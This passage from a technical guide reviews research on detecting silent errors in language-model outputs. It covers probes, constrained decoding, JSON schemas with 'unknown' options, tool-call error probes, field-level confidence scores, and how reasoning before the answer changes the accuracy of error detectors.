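The evidence for probes is stronger when they are compared with stated confidence. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe could tell the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98, but the models' replies gave almost no sign of the change. When asked for a confidence score, the models chose values at the two extremes, and their error rates were about the same at both.

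But the same probe could not predict which altered problems would end in a wrong final answer, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. A likely reason is that Goel and colleagues had trained it to recognize a bad earlier step, and every problem in this second test contained one. A probe trained on final answers might do better, so a team that wants to catch wrong answers should train on those instead of on earlier errors.

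### After a format change

It is safest to treat a probe in a new format as a new detector. Before launch, the team should generate and grade answers in that format, train a new probe on some of them, choosing the layer and token again, and test both the old and new probes on the rest. If the old probe does about as well as the new one, the team can keep it but should still reset the threshold. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for three of their models on 2,000 long answers each, which gives some idea of the work involved. If the product uses several formats, training on a mixture is a good start, since a mixture of long and short answers gave them the best overall results.

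Skipping these checks produces no error message. Suppose a team switches from phrases to sentences, and its code still reads the last token, which is now a full stop instead of "summer". The hidden state still has the same length, so the probe still returns a number between 0 and 1, and the monitoring page looks normal. Suppose the AUROC has dropped from 0.80 to 0.55. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then at a 10% false alarm rate the probe used to catch about 46% of the errors and now catches about 13%, while flagging answers at random would catch 10%. If the scores have also fallen, the old threshold will flag almost nothing, which the team could mistake for an improvement in the model.

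## JSON, tool calls and other machine-readable answers

A program that receives a model's answer usually needs it in a fixed form, such as a JSON object with certain fields. A schema lists the fields, the type of value each one takes and, for some fields, the only values allowed. Developers can describe the schema in the prompt and check the answer afterwards, or they can enforce it with constrained decoding. Constrained decoding ensures that the program can parse every answer, but it also changes the probabilities that token-probability detectors use and removes parse failures, which a program can notice without a detector.

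### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding adds a step between computing the probabilities and picking a token:

1. The model computes a probability p(t) for every token t in its vocabulary, as usual.

2. The decoding software compares the text so far with the schema and finds the legal tokens, meaning those that can still lead to a valid output.

3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, α, so that they add up to 1 again.

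4. It picks a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

For a legal token, the new probability is

q(t) = p(t)/α

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α the feasible mass.

Suppose a field accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.01 and everything else 0.97. Then α, the total probability of the allowed answers, is 0.03, and the mask rescales the two probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. On another question, the model might give "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.30, and the masked probability of "yes" would again be 0.67. A detector that reads only the masked probabilities would treat both as a moderately confident "yes", although the model gave 97% of its probability to other outputs in the first case and 10% in the second.

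The missing 0.97 isn't always a warning, though. It could belong to "The record doesn't say", which would be good evidence against "yes", or to "The answer is yes", which differs only in form. Reddy and colleagues point out that a model often gives an opening brace very little probability because it would normally begin with ordinary words. A small α is therefore more worrying at the value than at the brace, where it indicates little about the answer.

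Constrained decoding tends to make a model look more certain. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) measured the entropy of the token probabilities in a system that recommends web services, and found that constrained decoding consistently lowered it.

Wrong answers can still get low probabilities under a mask. In one example from Reddy and colleagues, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with only an answer field. It answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. The 27 had a probability of only 0.46, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged it. Much of the remaining probability was spread over other wrong numbers. When the model wrote an unconstrained draft first, 14 got a probability close to 1.

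### How the mask can create agreement

The mask can also mislead a sampling-based detector, because the mask checks only whether the text so far can still be completed. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) demonstrates this with a language that has two tokens, 0 and 1. The grammar allows 00000 and any five-digit string that starts with 1, so 17 strings are legal. If the model assigns the same probability to every five-digit string, each legal one should come out 1/17 of the time. But the model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes out half the time. Because of the mask, two samples would match about 27% of the time instead of 6%.

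A real schema can turn an admission of ignorance into a claim. Suppose the legal values of a field are "summer", "winter" and "no difference", and the model would have written "no idea". The mask allows "no" and then forces "difference". If this happens in most of the samples, the detector counts them as agreeing on a claim about astronomy.

*AdapTrack* (2025) shows that constrained decoding divides each valid output's original probability by the product of the α values at each step, where α is the total probability the model gave to legal tokens. Outputs that pass through steps with very low α therefore have their probability raised by the largest factor.

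Constrained decoding can make an answer more accurate while making its score harder to interpret. Reddy and colleagues found large losses in accuracy on math problems, but *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, once the model's reasoning is fixed, masking the final answer generally improves it by moving probability from invalid outputs to valid ones.

### Reading the probabilities without the mask

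A developer can recover the original probabilities by feeding the prompt and the finished answer back into the model without the mask, then reading the probability the model gives each token of the answer. This takes one pass because the model doesn't have to generate anything. In the example above, "yes" would get its original 0.02. The extra pass is unnecessary if the decoding software records α at each step, since multiplying the masked probability by α gives the same number (0.67 × 0.03 = 0.02).

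*Native Association* (Dmitriev and Liba, 2026) uses a replay to check what a small vision-language model reads in sports broadcasts. The model has 0.77 billion parameters and writes one structured record per frame, with each player's position, team and shirt number. Dmitriev and Liba work at WSC Sports, a company that uses such data. Generating a record takes about 1.2 seconds, and the replay adds roughly 10% to that time. The confidence in each field is the length-normalized probability of that field's tokens alone.

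For shirt numbers, this score had an AUROC of 0.879. The model's readings were right 71% of the time overall, 87% for the 70% of players it was most confident about, and 96% for the half it was most confident about. The raw scores were too high, with a calibration error of 0.12 to 0.15, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

Other scores from the same replay were nearly useless. Confidence in a player's position had an AUROC of 0.507. A score that compared only two legal continuations, starting another player's entry or moving on to the description, was also close to chance. Dmitriev and Liba attribute this partly to rescaling the probabilities over just two choices, as a mask does. They don't report a masked score for the shirt numbers, so the experiment shows that a replay can give a useful score but not how much removing the mask contributes.

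Unmasked scores also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang found that a short answer can get a low probability simply because the prompt did not ask for one. The prompt in the replay should therefore include the schema. Without it, the score for a bare "yes" partly measures how unlikely the model was to answer briefly and in JSON.

### A legal way to answer "unknown"

A simpler remedy is to let the model decline to answer, by offering "null", JSON's word for an empty value, in the prompt and including it among the legal values. Suppose 0.50 of the 0.97 in the yes-or-no example would then go to "null". The masked probabilities become 0.94 for "null", 0.04 for "yes" and 0.02 for "no", so the program receives an explicit empty value instead of a doubtful "yes".

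*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how much this helps. Thirteen models saw a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. They were asked to describe how people were reacting, so any description would be invented. They answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null in every field, or in JSON that required a value. The table shows how often they made up a reaction.

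| Model | Prose | JSON with an "unknown" option | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models, 0.8 to 26 billion parameters | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The effect of the format is clearest for GPT-5.5, which almost always wrote that there was nothing to report when answering in prose, used the "unknown" option every time it had one, and invented a reaction every time it didn't. Haiku has 0% in the last column, but in all 40 trials it wrote a prose explanation instead of JSON, which a receiving program would treat as a failure. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials.

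The type of field also mattered. In a second test, on support tickets that lacked a call transcript, GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list and enter a quotation as free text. It invented a mood for all 20 tickets, but wrote in the quotation field that no quote was available. A model can write a disclaimer in a text field, but it can select one from a fixed list only if the developer has included that option. The three Claude models refused to fill in the required fields for these tickets. When the tickets included the transcript, they and GPT-5.5 filled in every required field correctly, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals.

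Telling the models in the prompt not to infer a reaction worked well when they answered in prose. When the schema required a value, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. This part of the study used only ten trials per model.

The open models rarely used the "unknown" option. Usman also tested five of them with constrained decoding to guarantee that the option was available. In about 200 trials, they never used it for the three fields that described the reaction. But these models had also invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so the format was not the main cause of their errors.

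A null answer can also be wrong. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction, distinguishes a field that the model explicitly left empty from one that it left out of the output. It counts a hallucination when the model fills in a field that has no value in the source, and an omission when the model gives no value for a field that has one. A developer who adds an "unknown" option should measure both kinds of error, since a model could avoid every hallucination by answering null for every field.

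### Six ways to write a pizza order

The pizza experiment by Ahmed and colleagues is the most direct test of whether the choice of machine-readable format affects silent errors. It encodes each order in six lossless formats, so a program can convert any of the encodings back into the same structured order. The table shows how the encoding of "i want a pie with pepperoni and extra cheese" begins in each format, followed by the results as percentages of 1,357 test orders written by people.

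| Encoding | Start of the order | Qwen: correct | Qwen: silent error | Qwen: unparseable | Qwen: refused | LFM2: silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | `{"orders":[{"type":"p",` | 81.6 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 19.1 |
| Native brackets | `(ORDER (PIZZAORDER (NUMBER 1 )` | 85.8 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 17.9 |
| Shortened brackets | `(0 (P (N 1)` | 75.2 | 17.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 16.9 |
| Tags | `pizza n=1 extra=cheese` | 85.9 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 21.4 |
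| Symbols | `p 1 +cheese pepperoni` | 79.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.1 |
| Plain words | `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni` | 87.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 10.0 |

Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and LFM2.5-350M, separately for every encoding, with five training pool sizes and five random seeds, for a total of 300 runs. The figures in the table are averages over the five seeds for the largest pool. Training the same configuration twice could change accuracy by 1.5 points on Qwen and 4.9 on LFM2, so small differences are weak evidence. The gap in silent errors between plain words and the native brackets was clear for both models at every pool size.

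Writing the order in familiar words seems to improve accuracy. Shorter output does not explain the gain, because plain words and symbols have the same structure and almost the same number of tokens, yet Qwen was 7.8 points more accurate with the words. Shortening the labels inside the brackets to single letters made Qwen 10.6 points less accurate.

Negation is one example. When a customer says "no onions", the model repeats those words in the plain-word format. In the other formats, it has to translate them into a special construct or symbol, and it sometimes drops the negation or attaches it to the wrong topping. On Qwen, silent errors involving negation affected 0.2% of orders with plain words, 2.0% with the native brackets, and about 5% with JSON, the last figure being inferred from the study's published counts.

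Ahmed and colleagues conclude that plain words reduce silent errors "mostly by getting negation right", but their breakdown for Qwen only partly supports this. Negation accounts for a little under half of the difference between JSON and plain words, but only about 30% of the difference between the native brackets and plain words. Swapped values account for more of that second difference, about 43%. On LFM2, negation is the largest cause, at about 38%.

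Visible failures account for much of the rest. Answers in JSON and the native brackets were almost always readable, so most failures in those formats were silent, meaning they went through as wrong orders. Qwen failed on 18.4% of orders with JSON and 12.5% with plain words, and about four in five of the JSON failures were silent, compared with only about a third of the plain-word failures. The symbols were 6 points less accurate than the native brackets but still let fewer wrong orders through, so a team that compared only accuracy would choose the brackets and end up with more wrong orders.

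A parse failure therefore reveals an error without any extra check, and constrained decoding would remove that signal. Ahmed and colleagues did not use constrained decoding. If they had, the 4.6% of plain-word outputs that didn't parse would have become valid orders, some right and some wrong. In the worst case, with every one wrong and nothing else changed, silent errors would have doubled to 9.1%. That is still below the 14.9% for JSON, but plain words would have lost most of their advantage over the native brackets. A developer who wants to enforce a schema could first run the model without the constraint and treat a parse failure as a warning, even if a second, constrained attempt succeeds.

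In the pizza task, a refusal plays the same role as answering "unknown". Nearly a third of each training set consisted of invalid orders, such as chatter and requests for food that isn't on the menu, and the models learned to reply to these with a short refusal code. On new invalid orders, Qwen refused at least 95.9% of the time in every format. So even a very small model can learn to refuse when it should, although the small models that Usman tested, without any such training, ignored the option to do so. The trained models also refused 2% to 10% of real orders. With plain words, Qwen refused 6.1% of orders that included a greeting, a "please" or a thank-you, but only 2.6% of the others, because the computer-generated training orders didn't include these polite phrases.

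These results come from one task with a small vocabulary, and from fine-tuned models with fewer than a billion parameters. Ahmed and colleagues say the effect may shrink with scale, and a frontier model trained on vast amounts of JSON may handle negation inside it without trouble. They didn't test any error detectors, so it's unknown whether the silent errors that remain with plain words are easier or harder to detect than the ones with JSON.

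### Probes on tool calls

A tool call is a machine-readable request to run a function, such as one that books a flight, with a value for each of the function's parameters. A wrong value can do more harm in a tool call than in a chat, because the software may act on it before anyone reads it.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested whether probes can catch such errors. They gave 750 requests from a public benchmark to each of 18 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each call, leaving four models with high error rates out of the probe analysis.

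For most of the remaining models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. Probes on the middle and later layers worked best, and those on the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models of about 8 billion. The baseline was perplexity, 1 divided by the length-normalized probability of the call. Its mean AUROC was 0.62 for the 8-billion-parameter models and 0.80 for the 70-billion-parameter ones, so probes had a much smaller advantage on the large models.

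Perplexity is also a weak baseline, because predictable field names and punctuation dilute the effect of one doubtful value. A fairer test would score only the tokens of each value, but Yeats and colleagues did not try this.

Many of the probes that Yeats and colleagues trained on some types of error still had an AUROC above 0.75 when tested on other types, so they had not simply learned to recognize one kind of mistake. They transferred less well between datasets. On a larger set of about 35,000 calls, probes trained and tested on wrong values alone had an AUROC of at least 0.92, but when the training and test calls came from different datasets, the best AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75.

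These AUROCs can also make the probes seem more useful than they are in practice. To catch 90% of the errors, the probes had to also flag about 34% of the correct calls on the 70-billion-parameter models, and 50% to 60% on the smaller ones. Suppose a large model makes 1,000 calls and gets 895 right. Its probe would catch about 95 of the 105 errors and raise about 300 false alarms. That might be acceptable if each flag triggers an automatic check that uses little compute, but not if it interrupts a person.

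### Confidence in each field

A JSON object may have dozens of fields, and a reviewer can't work out which ones to check from a single score for the whole object. Small error rates in each field also add up. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) tested frontier models on extracting up to 56 kinds of personal information from short messages. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of its objects had no errors.

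A schema can't catch some of the mistakes that a person would easily see. In a sentence about selling a "stake in us", GPT-4.1-mini listed "us" as a location and left the company field empty, although the sentence named the company. In a message about a sex education seminar, it gave the recipient's sex as "sex". Both values pass validation because they are strings, as the schema requires.

Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, and the study tests Cleanlab's own scoring method, which its business customers use. The method asks a second model five questions about the output, some about the whole object and others about each field, and averages the results. It had the highest AUROC on all four datasets, for both whole objects and single fields. Average token probability performed inconsistently across models, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't provide token probabilities at the time of the test.

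The method combines the field scores into a score for the whole object using the harmonic mean, which stays low if any field is low. In the "us" example, two of the seven fields scored 0.05 and 0.19, and the other five scored 0.95. Their harmonic mean is 0.23. Their ordinary average is 0.71, which looks fairly safe because the five high scores dilute the two low ones. Averaging token probabilities over a long sentence has the same problem.

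Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested field-level detectors on business invoices. Kumar works at Perfios, a software vendor, and also proposes a method of his own. GPT-4o got about 27% of the fields wrong. The test set had only 267 fields, so the results are rough:

| Score for each field | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average log-probability of the value's tokens | 0.705 |
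| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
| Kumar's combined detector | 0.928 |

The combined detector has the model read each invoice twice, once to give a value for every field on a list and once to report whatever values it finds in the document. A value that appears only in the first reading is suspect, since the model may have made it up to fill the field. A classifier then combines the two readings with token probabilities, image sharpness and the text-recognition software's confidence.

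Signals from the text-recognition software alone gave an AUROC of 0.896. Kumar attributes this to many errors coming from the page rather than the model. If a blurred 8 reaches the model as a 3, the model will copy the 3 with high confidence every time, and neither token probabilities nor sampling will reveal the mistake.

The first three rows of the table understate how well token probabilities can detect errors. A classifier trained on several statistics of the probabilities from both readings, such as the lowest value and the entropy, reached 0.880 without any information about the image. Much of the gap between 0.705 and 0.928 therefore comes from training on 1,072 graded fields, which the simple scores don't use.

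Kumar's reported 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts the most confident 80% of fields can't be right as stated. Only 73.4% of all fields were correct, so even a perfect detector that accepted 80% of them would reach at most 92% accuracy. The abstract gives the 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which may cover fewer fields.

### What a schema removes and what it leaves

The tool-call study classifies errors by type, so it is possible to estimate how many a schema could prevent. Llama-3.3-70B got 10.5% of its calls wrong. About half of these errors were broken syntax, values of the wrong type, or invented names of functions or parameters, all of which a schema can rule out. The other half, 5.5% of all calls, were wrong values of the right type and calls that the request didn't need. For Qwen3-8B, a schema would leave a slightly higher share of the errors, 57%.

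The benefit may be smaller than this suggests, because preventing an invalid answer doesn't make the answer correct. If a model would have written "soon" in a field that takes a number, constrained decoding makes it write a number instead, and the program can no longer detect that something was wrong.

| Error | Effect of an enforced schema |
|---|---|
| Missing brace or other broken syntax | Removed |
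| Invented field or function name | Removed, though the model may choose the wrong legal name |
| Value of the wrong type | Removed, though the new value may be wrong |
| Missing required field | Removed, though the model may invent a value |
| Value outside the permitted list or range | Removed only if the schema states the limit |
| Wrong value of the right type | Left in place |
| Value for something the source doesn't mention | Left in place, and more likely if the field is required |
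| Null where the source has a value | Left in place |
| Valid tool call that the request didn't need | Left in place |

The fifth row is the easiest to improve. *SilentProbe* (2026) sent faulty parameter values to online services from 27 vendors. When the schema stated the limits in machine-checkable form, none of 111 faulty values failed silently. When the limits appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 did. The testers chose these values, but a validator checks a language model's values the same way. Moving a rule such as "at most 50 employees" from the description into the schema turns a silent error into a rejected request, provided that the software checks the value after the model generates it instead of blocking invalid values during generation.

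No schema can check whether a permitted value is true. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured validity and correctness separately for 21 models. The researchers work at JigsawStack, a vendor whose own model is in the ranking. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON that matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of its objects had every value right. The true error rate is lower, because the grading was strict and counted "United States" as wrong where the reference was "American". A team that monitored only validity would still see almost nothing wrong.

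Detectors for machine-readable answers should therefore be tested on outputs that have passed schema validation. In the tool-call study, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for a related model fine-tuned to use tools. But 79% of the Llama model's errors were values of the wrong type, which a few lines of code can catch. The high AUROC may be a poor measure of how well the probe finds a plausible wrong date.

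## Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can ask most others to do so. This usually makes the model more accurate. It also tends to make the remaining errors harder to detect from the answer alone, although the reasoning gives a detector more text to examine. The number of errors that reach the user unnoticed depends on all three effects.

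### Eight detectors with and without reasoning

Cheng and colleagues ran the broadest test of how chain of thought affects error detection. They first gave multiple-choice questions to small open models, asking either for a direct answer or for reasoning followed by an answer. In three separate reasoning prompts, they told the model to think step by step, asked which subproblems it had to solve first, and asked for multi-step reasoning with as many basic operations as possible in each step.

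On MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, the step-by-step prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6% but lowered the AUROC of its answer probabilities from 0.800 to 0.761. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same size trained to reason, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.4% and AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.642. Across these two models, three question sets and three prompts, AUROC fell in all 18 comparisons.

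The main experiment tested eight detectors on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using three sets of open questions and one set of news articles to summarize. Cheng and colleagues graded every response twice, once by matching its text against a reference and once by comparing meanings. They report that reasoning lowered AUROC in 440 of 768 settings, or 57%. Their tables contain results for only 726 of those settings, which makes the share 61%. On a fifth dataset, TruthfulQA, which they graded differently, the effects were mixed.

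The result depends a lot on the grader. For the seven detectors with complete results, AUROC fell in 221 of 336 settings (66%) when the grader matched text, but in only 177 (53%) when it compared meanings. If reasoning had no effect, AUROC would fall in about half of the settings by chance, so 53% is weak evidence of harm. The meaning-based grades also look unreliable. On HaluEval, a set of open questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy is 36% to 37% with all three reasoning prompts when the grader matches text. When it compares meanings, accuracy is 77% and 78% with two of the prompts and 39% with the third. Such a large gap between prompts probably comes from the wording of the responses.

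Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors based on consistency between samples hold up better than those based on internal states or on the model's judgment of its own answer. Counting the declines for each detector supports only part of this:

| Detector | What it uses | Settings in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | Attention patterns in one response | 41 of 96 (43%) |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of 15 samples | 48 of 96 (50%) |
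| Hidden score | Hidden states of one response | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Contradictions among 20 samples | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 of 96 (67%) |
| Sharpness | Token probabilities and hidden states | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | The model's own comparison of its samples | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Verbalized confidence | The model's stated certainty | 42 of 54 (78%) |

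The two consistency detectors, EigenScore and the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, held up better than perplexity and verbalized confidence. But the attention score, which is computed from the model's internal activity during a single response, had the fewest declines. This may be because it performed poorly to begin with. On trivia questions graded by text matching, its AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.55 before any reasoning, compared with 0.82 for the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT.

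Counting declines also ignores their size. On the same trivia questions, the step-by-step prompt lowered the entailment version's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.54 with the DeepSeek model. The same prompt raised EigenScore's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.80 with Llama-3.1-70B on questions about obscure people and things, where answers were graded by meaning. So reasoning before the answer can make sampling-based methods either worse or better at detecting errors.

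The AUROCs may overstate how well the detectors work. None is below 0.5, which is surprising when so many detectors are close to chance. With Mistral-7B, a high hidden score went with right answers on trivia and with poor summaries on news articles, yet the AUROC is above 0.5 for both. The AUROCs therefore seem to have been calculated without fixing in advance whether a high score means a good or a bad output, which a developer has to do.

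When asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film, for example, a model that reasons first may say it relied on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated certainty can rise from 0.2 to 1.0 even though its answer is still wrong. Repeated sampling offers some protection, since 3 of 15 samples in one detector and 1 of 20 in another gave the right film, *The Kentuckian*.

### Why a wrong answer looks certain

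A likely explanation for the weaker token probabilities is early commitment. By the time the model writes its answer, the reasoning has already settled what the answer will be. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains of thought that the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

A token-probability detector that scores only the final answer measures how probable that answer is given the one chain of reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose a model is asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun, 60% of its chains argue for summer and 40% for January, and the answer agrees with the chain 99% of the time. The overall probability of "summer" is about 0.6. But once the model has written "Summer is the hottest season, so the Earth must be closest then", the probability of "summer" is 0.99. The probability of "January" would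 be just as high after a chain that argued for January. The detector misses the uncertainty because it lies earlier in the output, where the model chose its line of argument.

A sampling-based detector should be less affected, because it generates a new chain of reasoning for each sample and would still find about six answers of "summer" for every four of "January".

The multiple-choice results from Cheng and colleagues fit this explanation. With the step-by-step prompt, the DeepSeek model's average entropy over the answer options on MMLU fell from 0.81 to 0.11, although the model still got 23% of the questions wrong. Wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones before reasoning, but afterwards most wrong answers had high probabilities too.

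*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tracked this change token by token in models that had to classify inputs as safe or unsafe, or decide whether a text contained a hallucination. The researchers cut off the reasoning after each token, made the model classify the input immediately, and recorded the probability of its verdict. When a model went on to raise a false alarm, that probability climbed steadily during the reasoning and ended close to 1. Some climb was inevitable because these cases all ended in the same wrong verdict, but a final probability of 0.6 would also have produced that verdict.

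*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. When the models reasoned before answering, scores based on the answer's token probabilities usually became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The scores increasingly measured whether the answer agreed with the model's reasoning, and that reasoning can consistently describe something that isn't in the image.

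### Switching reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in training as well as output, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. The study used 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. Including four models from other families, it collected 74,944 samples.

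The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. If n of the samples are wrong, and nₐ of these give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose five samples are wrong. If four of them give "summer" and one gives "March", C = (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. If two give "summer" and the other three all differ, C = 0.1. A high value is bad for a sampling-based detector.

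Reasoning raised the average collision index in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes on each of five benchmarks. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns show the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
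|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open answers | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME, open answers | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC, open answers | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond, four options | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

The model makes fewer errors with reasoning, and the remaining errors may come from harder questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that produced at least two wrong answers in each mode. The index was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence comes mostly from all nine being in the same direction.

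On open math questions, reasoning also reduced the variety of answers. Across MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave 522 different answers, right or wrong, without reasoning and 339 with it. On multiple-choice questions, its errors were concentrated on fewer options when it reasoned. A preference for a particular letter can't easily explain this, since the weights and the options were the same in both modes.

The last two columns of the table show the opposite effect. Averaged over all ten comparisons, the share of questions with mostly wrong answers fell from 36.9% to 13.6% with reasoning. On these questions, the result of a majority vote can depend on how the wrong answers are spread, although voting can't help if every sample is wrong. Reasoning therefore makes voting less useful on such questions but also makes them much less common.

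The net effect of reasoning on error detection varies by benchmark. With reasoning on, the AUROC of agreement between Qwen3-8B's samples fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.852 to 0.723 on MMLU-Pro, but hardly changed on GPQA-Diamond (0.735 to 0.742). Althoubi also pools the four benchmarks other than MATH-500 and finds a drop from 0.869 to 0.805, which probably overstates the harm. Without reasoning, the model answered only 19% of the AIME questions correctly, compared with 76% on MMLU-Pro, so a detector could score well just by distinguishing the two benchmarks. With reasoning, the two accuracies were much closer.

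The study contains a further hint of early commitment. Althoubi trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from six signals, including agreement, response length and the probability of the answer's tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer probability was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. So when the model reasoned first, a more probable answer was more likely to be wrong among responses that were similar on the other five signals. This doesn't mean that answer probability alone predicts error. The weights also have no confidence intervals, and for Qwen3-32B the weight was negative both without reasoning (−0.080) and with it (−0.379).

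### Reading the reasoning instead of the answer

If a model's uncertainty shows up in its reasoning instead of its answer, a detector can measure it there. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested this on models that reason about images. Entropy over the answer tokens detected errors worse than chance, while entropy over the reasoning tokens had an AUROC of 0.786. The length of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.776, so a developer could detect errors almost as well by counting the reasoning tokens.

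Detectors that use hidden states may need retraining. Cheng and colleagues used no trained probes and read hidden states at the layers earlier studies had recommended. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, instead trained a separate classifier on the activity of individual neurons for each prompting style. They tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in six subject areas.

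The average AUROC was 0.783 with direct answers and 0.806 with chain of thought. In 6 of the 30 combinations of model and subject, the model gave identical responses to both prompts. Among the other 24, chain of thought improved detection in 18 and made it worse in 6. The largest losses, 0.107 each, were for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia and Mistral-7B on science. So reasoning does not necessarily remove the signs of an error from a model's internal activity, at least for a detector trained on responses of the same kind.

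Some of the gains look suspiciously large. Mistral-7B's AUROC on trivia rose from 0.824 to 0.995, and two other models also exceeded 0.98. The classifiers may have learned to recognize responses that never reached a usable answer, which a grader would mark wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi also found that the classifiers relied on different numbers of neurons after reasoning, which they take as evidence that the signal moves to other neurons. That is plausible, but retraining a classifier with a different random seed also changed many of the neurons it selected.

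### Stated confidence after forced reasoning

Results seem to conflict on whether reasoning makes stated confidence better at detecting errors. In the tables from Cheng and colleagues, reasoning usually made it worse, but Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found a large improvement. They gave 270 open questions to a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and controlled how much it wrote before answering. When the model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

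Without reasoning, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56, barely better than chance. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. The model remained about 95% confident in its right answers, but its average confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

Reasoning made errors easier to detect even when it barely improved accuracy. On the factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers without reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.89 on these questions and used a similar number of tokens. It also detected errors better on math (0.86 compared with 0.73), but its majority answers were right only 25% of the time, compared with 56% for the answers written after reasoning.

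Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Podolak and Verma told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and the added "Wait" encouraged it to consider alternatives. Cheng and colleagues' prompts only asked for steps toward an answer, so the model was more likely to build a case for one answer than to look for others. A developer who wants useful confidence scores could therefore ask the model to list the alternatives it considered and the evidence against its answer. No experiment here compares such a prompt with ordinary chain of thought on the same model, so the developer would have to test it.

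Podolak and Verma also gave the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers mentioned in it and estimated how likely the first model was to choose each one. The entropy of these estimates detected errors with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for the first model's stated confidence after equally long reasoning. If the reasoning goes back and forth between Cambridge and London, a reader can see the doubt even if the final answer is just "Cambridge". Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report until it has explored the alternatives in writing. This is too strong, since probes can often detect errors before a model has written anything. It is safer to conclude that the model couldn't put that information into words before reasoning.

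### Checking the steps

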